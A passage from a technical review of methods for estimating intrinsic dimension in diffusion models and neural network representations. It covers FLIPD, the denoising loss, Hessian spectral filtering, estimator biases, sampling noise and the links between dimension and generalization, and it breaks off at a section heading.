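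An earlier method, LIDL, measured this slope by training a separate generative model at each of several noise levels. FLIPD computes it from one diffusion model at one noise level, using the Fokker-Planck equation, which describes how random noise changes a density over time. For plain Gaussian noise the equation is ∂*p*/∂*σ* = *σ*∇²*p*, where ∇²*p* is the sum of the second derivatives of *p*. Multiplying both sides by *σ*/*p* turns the left side into the slope and the right side into *σ*²∇²*p*/*p*. Since the score is the gradient of log *p*, ∇²*p*/*p* equals the trace of the score's derivative matrix plus the squared length of the score. Hence

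FLIPD(*x*) = *D* + *σ*² [ tr(∇*s*(*x*)) + ‖*s*(*x*)‖² ]

The trace is the sum of the rates at which each component of the score changes along its own coordinate. Many diffusion models also shrink the image as they add noise, and for those models the formula uses the shrunken image.

The formula gives the correct dimension when the data lie evenly on a flat *d*-dimensional subspace of *D*-dimensional space. The density is constant along the subspace, so the score and its derivative are zero in those directions. In each of the *D* − *d* perpendicular directions, the noisy data follow a Gaussian with variance *σ*². At displacement *z* in one of these directions, the log-density is −*z*²/(2*σ*²) plus a constant, the score is −*z*/*σ*², and its derivative is −1/*σ*². The trace is therefore −(*D* − *d*)/*σ*², and multiplying by *σ*² gives −(*D* − *d*). At a point on the subspace, *z* is zero in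 every perpendicular direction, so the squared length of the score is zero. The formula therefore gives *D* − (*D* − *d*) = *d*.

Kamkari and colleagues proved that FLIPD converges to the true dimension on flat subspaces as the noise goes to zero. *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models* (2025) extends the proof to curved manifolds. According to *Minimax Rate for Diffusion-Guided Local Intrinsic Dimension Estimation based on Fokker-Planck Equation* (2026), the error at a small noise level *σ* is of order *σ*², so halving the noise cuts the error to about a quarter. These results all assume an exact score.

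Computing the trace exactly takes *D* passes through the network. A standard shortcut, Hutchinson's estimator, multiplies the derivative matrix by a random vector and takes the dot product of the result with the same vector. On average, this dot product equals the trace. With a single random vector, Kamkari and colleagues' estimate took 0.2 seconds per image on Stable Diffusion.

In tests on artificial data, FLIPD always ranked the points correctly by dimension, although its estimates were sometimes inaccurate. For points from a mixture of 10-, 30- and 90-dimensional shapes in 100 dimensions, its average error was 1.3, against about 22 for expected simplex skewness, the estimator that did best in Binnie and colleagues' comparison. For a similar mixture of flat shapes in 800 dimensions, expected simplex skewness did better, with an error of 1.4 against 14.3 for FLIPD.

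### Negative dimensions

These tests used plain fully connected networks. On MNIST, one gave an average dimension estimate of about 130, similar to Stanczuk and colleagues' results. Kamkari and colleagues then switched to UNets, the convolutional networks that most image generators used at the time. The UNets generated better pictures, but the dimension estimates either did not converge or converged to a negative value.

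FLIPD can give negative values because it subtracts one large number from another. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 coordinates, so if its true dimension is 100, the trace term should be −2,972. If the learned score is 5% too steep in every perpendicular direction, the trace term becomes about −3,121 and the estimated dimension is about −49. Kamkari and colleagues suggest that UNets concentrate on fine detail and remove coarser noise less accurately, but they did not test this.

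They argue that the estimates still rank images correctly by complexity. With UNets, the rank correlation between FLIPD and the size of the image as a compressed PNG file was 0.82 to 0.88 on four datasets, while two neighbour-based estimators reached at most 0.44. Images with high estimates also looked more detailed. This is reasonable evidence that FLIPD measures complexity, but file size is not dimension, and fine texture may raise both the file size and the FLIPD estimate. A detector can work with a ranking alone, but its threshold would have to be set separately for each model, since the same score could mean different things in two networks.

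### The denoising loss

*A Connection Between Score Matching and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (Yeats, Jacobson and colleagues, 2025) estimates dimension from the training loss. The method adds noise to an image, has the model predict the noise, and sums the squared errors over all coordinates. The average of this sum over several noise samples is the estimate.

The loss equals the manifold's dimension *d* because a model cannot recover noise along the manifold. Suppose that the data lie on a flat sheet and noise moves a point both sideways and upwards. No data lie above the sheet, so the best prediction of the upward shift has zero error. The sideways shift turns one valid data point into another, so the model cannot tell where the point started. Its best guess is no shift, and the expected squared error is the variance of the noise, which is 1 in the network's units. Each direction along the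 manifold therefore adds 1 to the loss, and each perpendicular direction adds 0.

The argument holds only if the noise is small compared with the distances over which the manifold curves and the density changes, and if the data lie exactly on the manifold. If the data have a thickness *τ* in the perpendicular directions, each of those directions adds *τ*²/(*τ*² + *σ*²) to the estimated dimension. When *τ* is a tenth of the noise level *σ*, each direction adds only about 0.01, but 3,000 such directions add about 30.

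Yeats and colleagues prove that the average loss over the data can't fall below the average dimension, so an imperfect model tends to give estimates that are too high. At a single image, though, the loss can be lower than the dimension of the real data. A model that has stored the image can remove even the noise along the data manifold, because it always returns to that image. In *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (2026), Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues show that at small noise levels the loss equals the dimension of the model manifold. They use high values to find malformed images, while Ross and colleagues use low estimates from FLIPD and the normal bundle method to look for copied images.

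The loss can't be negative, and it is less sensitive than FLIPD to small errors in the score. In the example above, a score that is 5% too steep leaves a squared error of 0.0025 in each perpendicular direction, which raises the estimate from 100 to about 107. The method also needs no derivatives. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, it used about 60% as much memory as FLIPD.

Yeats and colleagues tested the denoising loss and FLIPD on five artificial shapes with 16 to 128 dimensions. With a transformer as the diffusion model and the best of three noise levels, the average error was 3.2 for the denoising loss and 4.3 for FLIPD, compared with about 20 for the maximum-likelihood estimator. The choice of network mattered more than the choice between the two methods. On a 32-dimensional torus, a fully connected network gave errors almost as large as the true dimension, about 29 for the denoising loss and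 at least 30 for FLIPD, while the maximum-likelihood estimator had an error of 3.

### Filtering the Hessian

The negative of the score's derivative matrix is the Hessian of the negative log-density, and its eigenvalues measure how sharply the density curves in each direction. As in the flat example, they are close to 0 along the manifold and close to 1/*σ*² in the perpendicular directions. FLIPD sums all the eigenvalues. *Losing dimensions* (2024) instead counts those close to 0, and Osada (2026), in *Local Hessian Spectral Filtering for Robust Intrinsic Dimension Estimation*, has made this kind of count computationally feasible for large images.

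Osada passes each eigenvalue *λ* through a smooth filter and adds up the results:

*f*(*λ*) = 1 / (1 + (|*λ*|/*κ*)^4), with *κ* = 0.1/*σ*²

An eigenvalue near zero counts as 1, while an eigenvalue of 1/*σ*², ten times the cut-off *κ*, counts as 0.0001. The 2,972 perpendicular directions therefore add only 0.3 together, and a 5% error in their eigenvalues barely changes the total.

Finding all the eigenvalues would be too slow, so Osada estimates the filtered sum with the Lanczos method, which repeatedly multiplies the Hessian by a random vector. Eight random vectors with five multiplications each are enough, for a total of 40 per image, while exact FLIPD needs 3,072 for a small colour image. Hutchinson's shortcut makes FLIPD about as fast, but in Osada's tests it raised the error to more than 12.9, compared with about 0.6 for the filter. Kamkari and colleagues had found that one random vector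 was enough at low noise, but they checked only whether the ranking of the images stayed the same.

Across nine artificial datasets with 100 to 3,072 coordinates, the filter's average error was 6.6 and FLIPD's was 307. The gap was widest for a mixture of curved 10-, 80- and 200-dimensional shapes in 3,072 dimensions, where the filter's error was 5 and FLIPD's was 1,241. FLIPD was slightly more accurate on several flat datasets. Osada used UNets for all of these tests, and FLIPD was already known to fail on UNets, so the filter's advantage would probably be smaller with a network better suited to FLIPD. The main comparison also omits the denoising loss, which would have been a stronger baseline.

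The filter also depends on an accurate score. Training the model on a tenth of the data raised the error only from 6.9 to 7.5 on one curved mixture. But Osada notes that a low training loss may not guarantee a correct Hessian on complex real images.

### Choosing the noise level

All four methods require a noise level, which plays the same role as the number of neighbours in a neighbour-based estimate. In theory, very low noise is best, but learned scores become unstable there, while higher noise hides small variations. At the centre of Gaussian data, FLIPD counts a direction in which the data have standard deviation *τ* as *τ*²/(*τ*² + *σ*²) of a dimension, where *σ* is the noise level. This is the same fraction as in the thickness formula. It is close to one if *τ* is much larger than *σ*, one half if they are equal, and close to zero if *τ* is much smaller.

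Kamkari and colleagues checked this on Gaussian data with a standard deviation of 0.01 in three directions, 1 in another three and about 32 in the remaining four. The estimate was 7 at low noise and 4 at a noise level of about 6, and each is correct at its own scale.

Real images may have no such steps. Yeats and colleagues generated cat pictures with Stable Diffusion 3.5 and estimated their dimension at a range of noise levels. The estimates fell from most of the 16,384 dimensions of the compressed code at the lowest noise level to nearly zero at the highest. FLIPD and the denoising loss ranked the pictures similarly by dimension at each level, but a single estimate for a picture would mean little without the noise level.

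Kamkari and colleagues computed the FLIPD estimate at 50 noise levels and used an algorithm to find where the curve of estimates levels off. This worked with fully connected networks but failed with UNets. For Stable Diffusion, they chose the noise level at which ranking images by estimated dimension seemed to them to best fit the images' content.

Osada's check is less subjective. It measures the share of eigenvalues close to the cut-off, which should be almost zero if the cut-off lies in the gap between the two groups. The share is also zero when the noise is so high that both groups fall on the same side of the cut-off, so a user also has to look at the eigenvalues themselves. If no gap exists at any noise level, the data have no clear dimension at that image, or the model has not learned it.

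## Testing whether an estimate can be trusted

An estimator returns a number for any cloud of points, even one that doesn't lie on a manifold. For neural representations, this number is usually too low and depends on how far apart the points are, and estimates for a single input are noisy. A detector can still work if the estimates have a constant bias, because it only has to rank inputs, but the same bias would make a claim about how many degrees of freedom a network uses wrong.

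### Underestimation in high dimensions

Schulte and Rügamer drew 5,000 points evenly from balls of known dimension and applied TwoNN and the maximum-likelihood estimator. Both underestimated the dimension, and the error grew with the true dimension for every number of neighbours tried. Adding ambient coordinates to a 50-dimensional ball made almost no difference. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (Huang, Chen and Chung, 2026) also reports that distance-based estimates tend to be too low. On its 24 benchmark shapes, the average error was about 19% for the maximum-likelihood estimator and 11% for TwoNN.

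The cause is sparse data. Both estimators assume that a point's neighbours are close enough for the density around it to be even. But in a 70-dimensional ball of radius 1, a smaller ball at the centre needs a radius of about 0.89 to have an expected count of one out of 5,000 points. Most points lie near the surface, and a ball that grows around one of them extends increasingly beyond the data. The neighbour count therefore grows more slowly than the 70th power of the radius, which lowers the estimate. More data hardly helps, since reducing that radius from 0.89 to 0.5 would take 2^70 points, or about 10^21.

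Estimators tend to underestimate the dimension of high-dimensional balls and spheres, and uneven density makes this much worse, according to *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*. Noise raises estimates instead. In the survey's noisy tests, TwoNN's estimates went from too low to too high as the sample grew, so an estimate can look accurate at one sample size because the two errors happen to cancel.

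Researchers often call their estimates lower bounds and rely only on comparisons between them. These comparisons are reliable if a higher true dimension always produces a higher estimate, but Schulte and Rügamer argue that this does not hold for the layers of a network.

### Why a network cannot raise the dimension

The argument uses the Lipschitz property of the functions that networks compute. A function is Lipschitz if, for some fixed number *L*, the distance between any two outputs is at most *L* times the distance between their inputs. Linear and convolutional layers, common activation functions, pooling, normalization and residual additions are all Lipschitz, and so is any chain of them.

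Take an input *x* that a layer maps to *y*, and consider the ball of radius *r* around *x*. The layer moves every point of this ball to within *Lr* of *y*. The ball of radius *Lr* around *y* therefore contains at least as much probability mass as the original ball did. If μ is the distribution before the layer and ν the distribution after it,

ν(B(*y*, *Lr*)) ≥ μ(B(*x*, *r*))

Suppose the mass within a distance *r* of *x* is roughly *C* *r*^*d*. Then the mass within a distance *s* = *Lr* of *y* is at least (*C*/*L*^*d*) *s*^*d*. The stretching factor *L* changes only the constant, which doesn't affect the dimension in the limit of small balls. As the ball around *y* shrinks, its mass falls no faster than the *d*th power of the radius, so the dimension at *y* is at most *d*.

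A layer can therefore stretch a sheet, fold it or flatten it into a line, but cannot turn it into a solid. This means the pointwise dimension can only fall or stay the same from one layer to the next. Yet in almost every network researchers have measured, the estimates rise in the early layers before they fall. This rise could not happen if a higher true dimension always gave a higher estimate. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the estimates do not follow the true dimension even in relative terms.

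They also checked whether a mixture of classes with different dimensions could explain the rise. The theorem applies to each manifold in a union separately, and dimension estimates for single ImageNet classes still rose in ResNet-34, an image classifier.

Some network components are not Lipschitz everywhere. Standard self-attention, which combines information across a language model's tokens, is Lipschitz only on bounded inputs, but a finite vocabulary and a limited text length keep its inputs bounded. Top-*k* gating, which sends an input to a few of many sub-networks, is discontinuous, but this is probably harmless too. The gate divides the inputs into finitely many regions, the layer can still be Lipschitz within each one, and a finite union of pieces has no higher dimension than its highest-dimensional piece.

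A language model's representations have an exact dimension of zero. If a representation has probability *c*, every ball around it has probability at least *c*, however small its radius *r*. As *r* shrinks, log *c* stays fixed while log *r* goes to minus infinity, so their ratio goes to zero.

Schulte and Rügamer do not extend this result to images. They regard the finite set of pixel values as a side effect of digital storage, since light varies continuously and one photograph can blend smoothly into another, which tokens cannot do. This is a choice about what to idealize, because the set of images that a computer can store is also finite, like the set of prompts.

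### What changes from layer to layer

Schulte and Rügamer measured neighbour distances in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B to find out what affects the estimates. The distances grew from layer to layer. In the early layers, the distances to the 1st and 2nd neighbours grew by about as much as those to the 32nd and 64th, which brought their ratios closer to one.

Suppose a point's two nearest neighbours are at distances 10 and 12. The ratio is 1.2, and the local TwoNN estimate is 1/log 1.2, or about 5.5. Adding 10 to both distances gives 20 and 22, a ratio of 1.1 and an estimate of 10.5. Doubling both distances instead gives 20 and 24, and the estimate stays at 5.5.

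Schulte and Rügamer then looked for the cause of this growth. The vectors in all three models have 4,096 coordinates at every layer, so the ambient dimension cannot be the cause. Average cosine similarity between prompts also changed little, staying near 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and near 0.8 in Pythia. But the lengths of the vectors grew in much the same pattern as the neighbour distances, and they think this is very likely why the distances grew.

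Growing vector lengths can only be part of the explanation, because expansion changes the distance ratios only if it is uneven. In the convolutional networks that Schulte and Rügamer measured, the estimates rose in the early layers even though the vectors mostly became shorter with depth.

Spectral entropy measures one kind of unevenness. It starts from the variance along each principal direction of the centred vectors. If *p*ᵢ is the share of the total variance along direction *i*, the von Neumann entropy is

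*S* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

The entropy *S* is zero if all the variance lies in one direction and log *D* if it is spread equally over *D* directions, so *e*^*S* serves as an effective number of directions. Entropy can rise from layer to layer, because a layer can stretch directions that had little variance. Schulte and Rügamer found that entropy rose and fell with the dimension estimates in language models, convolutional networks and vision transformers. They suggest that the estimates mainly reflect how evenly variance is spread over linear directions.

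The suggestion is plausible, but it rests on the similarity of two curves, and many quantities could rise and then fall across a network's layers. The two measures also differ in that entropy depends on the whole dataset and the estimators only on near neighbours. However, the rise remains after correcting for underestimation. Huang and colleagues calibrated an estimator against simulated data of known dimension and applied it to four convolutional networks, where its estimates rose and fell just as TwoNN's did. At the peak layers these estimates were 115 to 248, but a second version that differed only in also matching the average angle between neighbours gave 17 to 37 for the same activations. The shape of such a profile therefore seems much more reliable than the estimated values.

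### Dimension at a finite scale

A defender of the estimates can reply that they describe how the number of neighbours grows between two particular radii, not in infinitely small balls. That quantity can rise without contradicting the theorem.

A Lipschitz layer can raise the estimate without raising the true dimension. Suppose that 1,000 points are spread evenly over a square with sides of length 1, and that they also vary in 18 other directions by a ten-thousandth as much. Nearest neighbours on the square are about 0.016 apart, far more than the small variations, so the estimate is about 2. A layer that multiplies the 18 small directions by 10,000 is Lipschitz and leaves the true dimension at 20, but the estimate rises from 2 towards 20. The entropy also rises, because the variance is now spread equally over 20 directions. The reply is therefore compatible with Schulte and Rügamer's own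 interpretation.

I think the reply is correct, but it means that the estimate no longer counts degrees of freedom, only the directions large enough to detect at the typical distance between neighbours. That distance depends on the sample size and on how each layer scales its coordinates. A fall in the estimate therefore doesn't show that a network has discarded information, because one layer can shrink a direction until it is undetectable and the next can enlarge it again. Schulte and Rügamer propose, as a minimum requirement for future estimators, that their values should not rise across Lipschitz layers. An estimator that uses neighbour distances could meet this requirement only if the neighbours were closer together than the smallest real variation in the data.

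A finite-scale estimate is easiest to defend at a plateau, where it stays nearly constant as the scale changes. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) reviews the reasoning. If the neighbours are farther apart than the noise but too close for curvature to matter, *d* of the local variances are large and the rest are small, so the estimate settles at *d*. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024) applies this idea to language models by choosing one scale for each combination of model and text collection. For Pythia on one collection, it uses the 32nd neighbour, with the 16th and 64th as checks.

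Some representations have no plateau. *Symmetry without a manifold* (Kam, Bessafi and Cadet, 2026) studies networks that learn addition modulo a prime. The exact solution places the numbers so symmetrically that each has two nearest neighbours at exactly the same distance. TwoNN divides by the logarithm of the ratio of these two distances, which is zero. Adding a little noise makes the distances differ by roughly the size of the noise, so the estimate becomes finite but inversely proportional to the noise. Kam and colleagues observed this inverse relationship over a 30-fold range of noise levels, while a real torus gave a stable estimate near 2. On the embeddings of one trained network, TwoNN returned a dimension of 68 in a 64-dimensional space.

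The vocabulary of a language model is also a finite set of points, though a far less regular one. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested the embedding tables of four models. For each token, they counted the other tokens within a growing radius and plotted the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of the radius. The slope of this plot is the dimension, and it should stay constant on a manifold without sharp curvature. A significant change of slope is therefore evidence against a manifold at that token. They also tested a looser hypothesis, under which the slope may fall as the radius grows but may not rise. A thick thread fits this hypothesis because it is three-dimensional at small radii and one-dimensional at large ones.

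In each model, between 33 and 68 tokens from a vocabulary of about 32,000 to 50,000 failed the manifold test, and in three of the models a few tokens also failed the looser test. A single failure is enough to reject a smooth manifold for the whole vocabulary, but only if the test used small enough radii. Robinson and colleagues chose the maximum radius by inspecting plots for a sample of tokens, and they note that a sharply curved manifold could still fit the data. The effect of scale is clearer, with the median dimension falling from 389 at small radii to 14 at larger ones for GPT-2, and from 48 to 6 for Mistral 7B.

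These results concern the embedding table, before any layer has processed the text. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* argues that the later representations do lie on a smooth manifold, partly because their estimated dimension is only 1–3% of that of the ambient space. A low estimate is weak evidence for this, since tight clusters of points can also produce a low estimate when there is no manifold.

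Osman and colleagues' work on final words supports finite-scale estimates better, but also shows how they can mislead. In Qwen3-8B, the estimate peaked in the middle layers at all six scales, both where a passage's neighbours ended in the same word and where they ended in other words, so the peak is unlikely to be an accident of one choice of *k*. Some datasets also had a second, sharper peak in the last layers, which Osman and colleagues consider an artefact. They found that the share of a passage's nearest neighbours ending in the same word was close to 100% through the early and middle layers, but fell to 20–40% by the end in the most varied datasets. Where *k* was about equal to the number of passages per word, the estimate switched partway through the network from measuring variation among uses of one word to measuring differences between words, and the switch looked like a peak.

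### Sampling noise

Even with the right scale and no bias, an estimate for a single input is uncertain. Under the maximum-likelihood model, the sum of the *k* − 1 log-ratios follows a gamma distribution whose standard deviation is its mean divided by √(*k* − 1). The estimate therefore has a relative error of about 1/√*k*, or 22% with 20 neighbours and 10% with 100.

Suppose that ordinary inputs have a local dimension of 20 and the inputs a detector should catch have a local dimension of 22. If the estimates are roughly normal, their standard deviations are 20/√*k* and 22/√*k*, and

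AUROC = Φ(2√*k* / √(20² + 22²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With the alarm threshold at 22, the detector catches half of the 22-dimensional inputs:

| Neighbours | Standard error at dimension 20 | AUROC | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.5 | 0.62 | 33% |
| 100 | 2.0 | 0.75 | 16% |
| 500 | 0.9 | 0.93 | 1% |

The normal approximation is rough at 20 neighbours, where the estimates are skewed, but this doesn't change the conclusion that a 10% difference in dimension is very hard to detect on one input unless *k* is large. Dimensions of 20 and 40 would be easy to tell apart, with an AUROC of about 0.98 at 20 neighbours. Averages over a dataset are much less noisy. A TwoNN estimate from 10,000 points has a sampling error of about 1% if the neighbourhoods are close to independent, so the main concerns are bias and scale.

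A larger *k* makes the estimate less local, so many of the neighbours may lie outside the input's own cluster. Finding 500 neighbours instead of 20 within the same radius requires a reference set 25 times as large.

### A checklist

Six tests cover most of these problems. None needs more than the saved activations and some simulated data.

1. Run the estimator on synthetic data of known dimension, with the same sample size and settings. Ong, Bobrowski and colleagues (2026), in *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality*, do this with Gaussian samples and use the results to correct their estimates. Simulation also shows whether the estimator can still tell high dimensions apart. The synthetic shapes should include some that extend much farther in some directions than in others, which *HomID* (2025) identifies as a neglected cause of failure.

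2. Repeat the estimate over a wide range of *k*, and report the whole curve. A plateau supports a single value. A steady trend means that the value belongs to one scale, and an estimate above the ambient dimension means that something has gone wrong. For text, it is worth checking how many neighbours share the input's final word.

3. Repeat it on random subsamples. With *k* fixed, subsampling also changes the scale. Halving both the sample and *k* keeps the radius about the same, and any remaining spread is then mostly sampling noise.

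4. Control for the lengths of the vectors, either by comparing groups with matching lengths or by centring the vectors and rescaling them to length one. Huang and colleagues multiplied each point of a 70-dimensional Gaussian cloud by a random factor that typically varied by about 25%. The estimate from DANCo, which uses both distances and angles, fell from 71.9 to 22.8, and dividing the factors out restored it. The distance part alone still gave 71.2, so estimators that use only distances may be less sensitive. Rescaling to length one can itself remove one real direction of variation.

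5. Generate Gaussian vectors with the same covariance matrix as the representations, and estimate their dimension at the same sample size. If these vectors reproduce the difference between two layers or two groups, the spread of variance is enough to explain it. This would test Schulte and Rügamer's explanation more directly than comparing curves does. If the real representations give a much lower estimate than the Gaussian vectors, they probably contain curvature or clusters that the covariance matrix misses.

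6. Compute the spectral entropy of the same vectors, and check whether intrinsic dimension predicts anything that entropy does not. Entropy describes a dataset, so a detector for single inputs needs other baselines, such as the length of the input's vector and its distance to the *k*th neighbour. With images, visual complexity is a further alternative explanation. If a simpler score separates the cases equally well, there is little reason to prefer the dimension estimate.

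## Comparing trained models and following their training

A dimension estimate can describe a whole model instead of a single input. Researchers have used such estimates to rank trained models by how well they generalize to new data, and to detect when a model starts to memorize during training. Both uses average over many inputs, so sampling noise is a minor problem. A bigger problem is that another factor, such as model size, may affect both a model's dimension and its accuracy.

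### The last hidden layer and test accuracy

Later work builds on a pattern that Ansuini and colleagues found by running ImageNet photographs through 14 trained classifiers (AlexNet, eight versions of VGG and five of ResNet). Within single categories of image, the TwoNN estimate of intrinsic dimension rose and then fell across the layers. In VGG and ResNet, it peaked at 100 to 120, between a fifth and two fifths of the way through the network.

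The last hidden layer was the useful one for ranking the networks. Networks with a lower dimension in this layer, measured on about 2,000 training images from all categories, tended to have a lower top-5 error, which is the share of test images whose correct label is not among the network's five highest-ranked labels. The correlation between dimension and error was 0.94 across all 14 networks and 0.99 among the five ResNets.

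Several checks suggest that training produces the low values. In a VGG-16 with random weights, the estimated intrinsic dimension hardly changed from layer to layer. A count of linear directions, by contrast, gave much the same profile across layers for the trained and untrained networks. For Gaussian vectors with the same covariance as the last hidden layer of the trained VGG-16, the estimate was far higher than for the real representations and kept growing with the sample size, so the spread of variance over linear directions can't explain the low value.

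They also suggest that the estimate may rise in early layers because those layers remove a few large but irrelevant variations that hide smaller ones. When they added a random amount of brightness to each MNIST digit, the estimate for the input images fell from about 13 to 3, because differences in brightness dominated the distances between images. A small network trained on these images still reached about 98% accuracy, and its estimates rose before falling, which had not happened with the original digits.

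When the same small network had to memorize shuffled labels, its estimated intrinsic dimension grew through the second half of the network and, at the output, nearly reached the maximum possible value, which is the number of output units. Ansuini and colleagues suggest that such a rise could show, without any test data, that a network was trained on inconsistent labels. But completely random labels are an extreme case, and the estimates for a network trained with a few wrong labels may look quite different.

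The 0.94 correlation with accuracy is also less informative than it looks, because the 14 networks come from three families and differ in depth, size and design. Among the ResNets, the deeper networks are also more accurate, and five networks are not enough to separate the effect of depth from that of dimension.

### A theoretical reason and its limits

Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, give a theoretical reason to expect higher error at higher dimension. Suppose that a network fits all its training data perfectly. Its loss on a test image then depends on how far the image is from the nearest training example, provided that neither the network's output nor the correct label changes too quickly with distance. For *N* examples on a *d*-dimensional manifold, that distance shrinks in proportion to *N*^(−1/*d*). Applied to the last hidden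 layer, the argument gives an upper bound on the test loss *L*:

log *L* ≲ −(1/*d*) log *N* + constant

With 1,000 training examples, the factor *N*^(−1/*d*) is 0.50 in ten dimensions and 0.71 in twenty. Halving the factor requires about 1,000 times as much data in ten dimensions and about a million times as much in twenty.

They tested this with six ResNet and VGG networks on two-class problems from eleven datasets, seven of medical scans and four of ordinary images, with 500 to 1,750 training images each. Test loss generally rose with the dimension of the last hidden layer. That layer's dimension was also usually lower than that of the images, as one would expect if the network discards details that don't matter for the task.

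Much of the variation in these experiments comes from the datasets, so the result does not show which of two networks trained on the same images is better. Intrinsic dimension is also not enough to predict the loss. When Konz and Mazurowski compared datasets with similar intrinsic dimensions, networks trained on medical scans did much worse than networks trained on ordinary images. They attribute at least part of this gap to "label sharpness", a measure of how similar two images can be and still have different labels. For example, a breast scan with a small tumour may differ from a healthy scan in only a few pixels, whereas a picture of a cat differs from a picture of a truck in almost all of them.

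### A larger comparison and the effect of model size

In *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026), Yu, Ma and colleagues tested the same idea on newer networks. They ran a large set of natural photographs through pretrained models, computed the maximum-likelihood estimate of intrinsic dimension around each image's representation with 100 neighbours, and averaged the estimates for each model. The main analysis used ConvNeXt, a family of convolutional networks of many sizes. Models with a lower average had higher accuracy on ImageNet. Their representations were also more similar to those of the most accurate model, and better at predicting brain activity in people who had viewed the same photographs.

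The correlations were strongest with few neighbours. They weakened as the neighbourhoods grew, and with some estimators they changed sign. Yu and colleagues conclude that local dimension, but not global dimension, predicts generalization. The earlier result from Ansuini and colleagues fits this conclusion because, although they reported one value per dataset, they computed it from each point's two nearest neighbours.

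Yu and colleagues then pooled 20 ConvNeXt models with 20 ResNets, 8 ResMLPs (which use neither convolution nor attention) and 3 vision transformers. The correlations were weaker but still statistically significant, and average dimension did not differ systematically between the families. They used the neighbourhood sizes that had worked best in the earlier analysis, 50 for accuracy and 1,000 for brain activity. Since ConvNeXt models appear in both analyses, reusing those sizes probably makes the pooled correlations somewhat stronger than they would be on entirely new models.

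Model size is a more serious problem. In their analysis of scale, the logarithm of the number of parameters had a correlation of −0.756 with dimension and 0.949 with ImageNet accuracy. If size were the only link between dimension and accuracy, the two would still have a correlation of about −0.756 × 0.949, or −0.72. The correlation that remains after removing the linear effect of size is

*r*(*d*,*a* | *s*) = [*r*(*d*,*a*) − *r*(*d*,*s*) *r*(*a*,*s*)] / √[(1 − *r*(*d*,*s*)²)(1 − *r*(*a*,*s*)²)]

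where *d* is dimension, *a* is accuracy and *s* is size. A raw correlation of −0.8 between dimension and accuracy would shrink to −0.40, and one of −0.7 would become slightly positive. A strong raw correlation is therefore compatible with dimension telling us almost nothing that the parameter count does not.

Models pretrained on larger datasets also had lower dimension and higher accuracy. Yu and colleagues take this as a geometric explanation of why scale helps. Scale could equally improve accuracy in some other way and lower the dimension as a side effect. Comparing models of equal size trained on equal amounts of data would help decide between these explanations.

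### Predicting failure on new classes

Lower dimension can also be a bad sign. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) found that a lower "effective dimension" in a classifier's representations predicted worse performance when those representations were used for classes the network had never seen. They measured this dimension using only images from the classes the network was trained on.

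This effective dimension is not a nearest-neighbour estimate. It describes the cloud of points that one class forms in the last layer before the classifier's output, and it comes from a theory of how easily flat boundaries can separate such clouds. The theory imagines projecting the clouds onto random subspaces with fewer and fewer dimensions. The critical number, *N*, is the smallest number of dimensions in which a flat boundary still separates the classes at least half of the time. For *P* classes,

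*N* = *P* *D* / [*Ψ* (1 + 1/*R*²)]

Here *D* is the effective dimension and *R* is the effective radius. The radius measures the spread of a class relative to the distance of its centre from the origin. The utility *Ψ* lies between zero and one, and is low if the network has compressed a class without making it easier to separate. For two classes with *D* = 10, *R* = 1 and *Ψ* = 0.9, *N* is about 11. The points that matter most for placing the boundary have the most weight, so a direction that doesn't affect the classification contributes little. For randomly placed spheres, *D* equals the ordinary dimension of the sphere.

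Chou and colleagues trained several kinds of network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, with four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and two training algorithms. All the networks had training accuracy above 99% and test accuracy between 88% and 95%. They then froze each network and trained a new output layer, called a linear probe, on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes differ from those of CIFAR-10. Probe accuracy varied widely between networks with similar accuracy on CIFAR-10. Lower effective dimension and lower utility were associated with lower probe accuracy across architectures, network sizes and training algorithms. The participation ratio of each class, a much simpler measure, also predicted probe accuracy well, while CIFAR-10 accuracy was a weak and inconsistent predictor.

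A plausible reason for the reversal is that the best representation depends on the task. A network that only has to tell cats from trucks can ignore the differences between breeds of cat. This lowers the dimension of the cat class and makes the original task easier, but it discards information needed to tell breeds apart later. Chou and colleagues call this overspecialization. Higher dimension is not always better, though, since untrained networks have very high effective dimensions and generalize poorly. The reversal also seems specific to new classes, because CIFAR-10 test accuracy was the best predictor on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted images from the original ten classes.

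Chou and colleagues next tried the two measures on 20 pretrained ImageNet architectures, each available with an older and a newer set of weights. The newer weights always had higher ImageNet accuracy. For one RegNet model, a convolutional network, ImageNet accuracy was 78.0% with the older weights and 80.9% with the newer ones. However, its effective dimension fell from 11.1 to 8.6, and its probe accuracy on pictures of aircraft fell from 42.8% to 25.9%.

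They made a prediction only when both measures clearly favoured the same set of weights, which happened for 14 of the architectures in their results table. Over nine new datasets, 92 of the 126 predictions (73%) were right, compared with 37% for choosing the weights with the higher ImageNet accuracy.

That comparison makes the geometric measures look better than they are. If the more accurate weights win only 37% of the time, a rule that always picks the older weights is right about 63% of the time without measuring anything. In the paper's table, the older weights won 85 of the 126 comparisons with a prediction, and the geometric measures predicted 92 correctly. The difference of seven comes entirely from one architecture, a Wide ResNet, for which the measures correctly favoured the newer weights. Eight of the 14 architectures are RegNets, so a shared change in the training recipe could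 explain many of the results. In the largest vision transformer, the newer weights had a lower dimension but still did better on seven of the nine datasets. The CIFAR-10 experiments are stronger evidence because the architecture was fixed and the original accuracy varied little.

### Wrong labels during training

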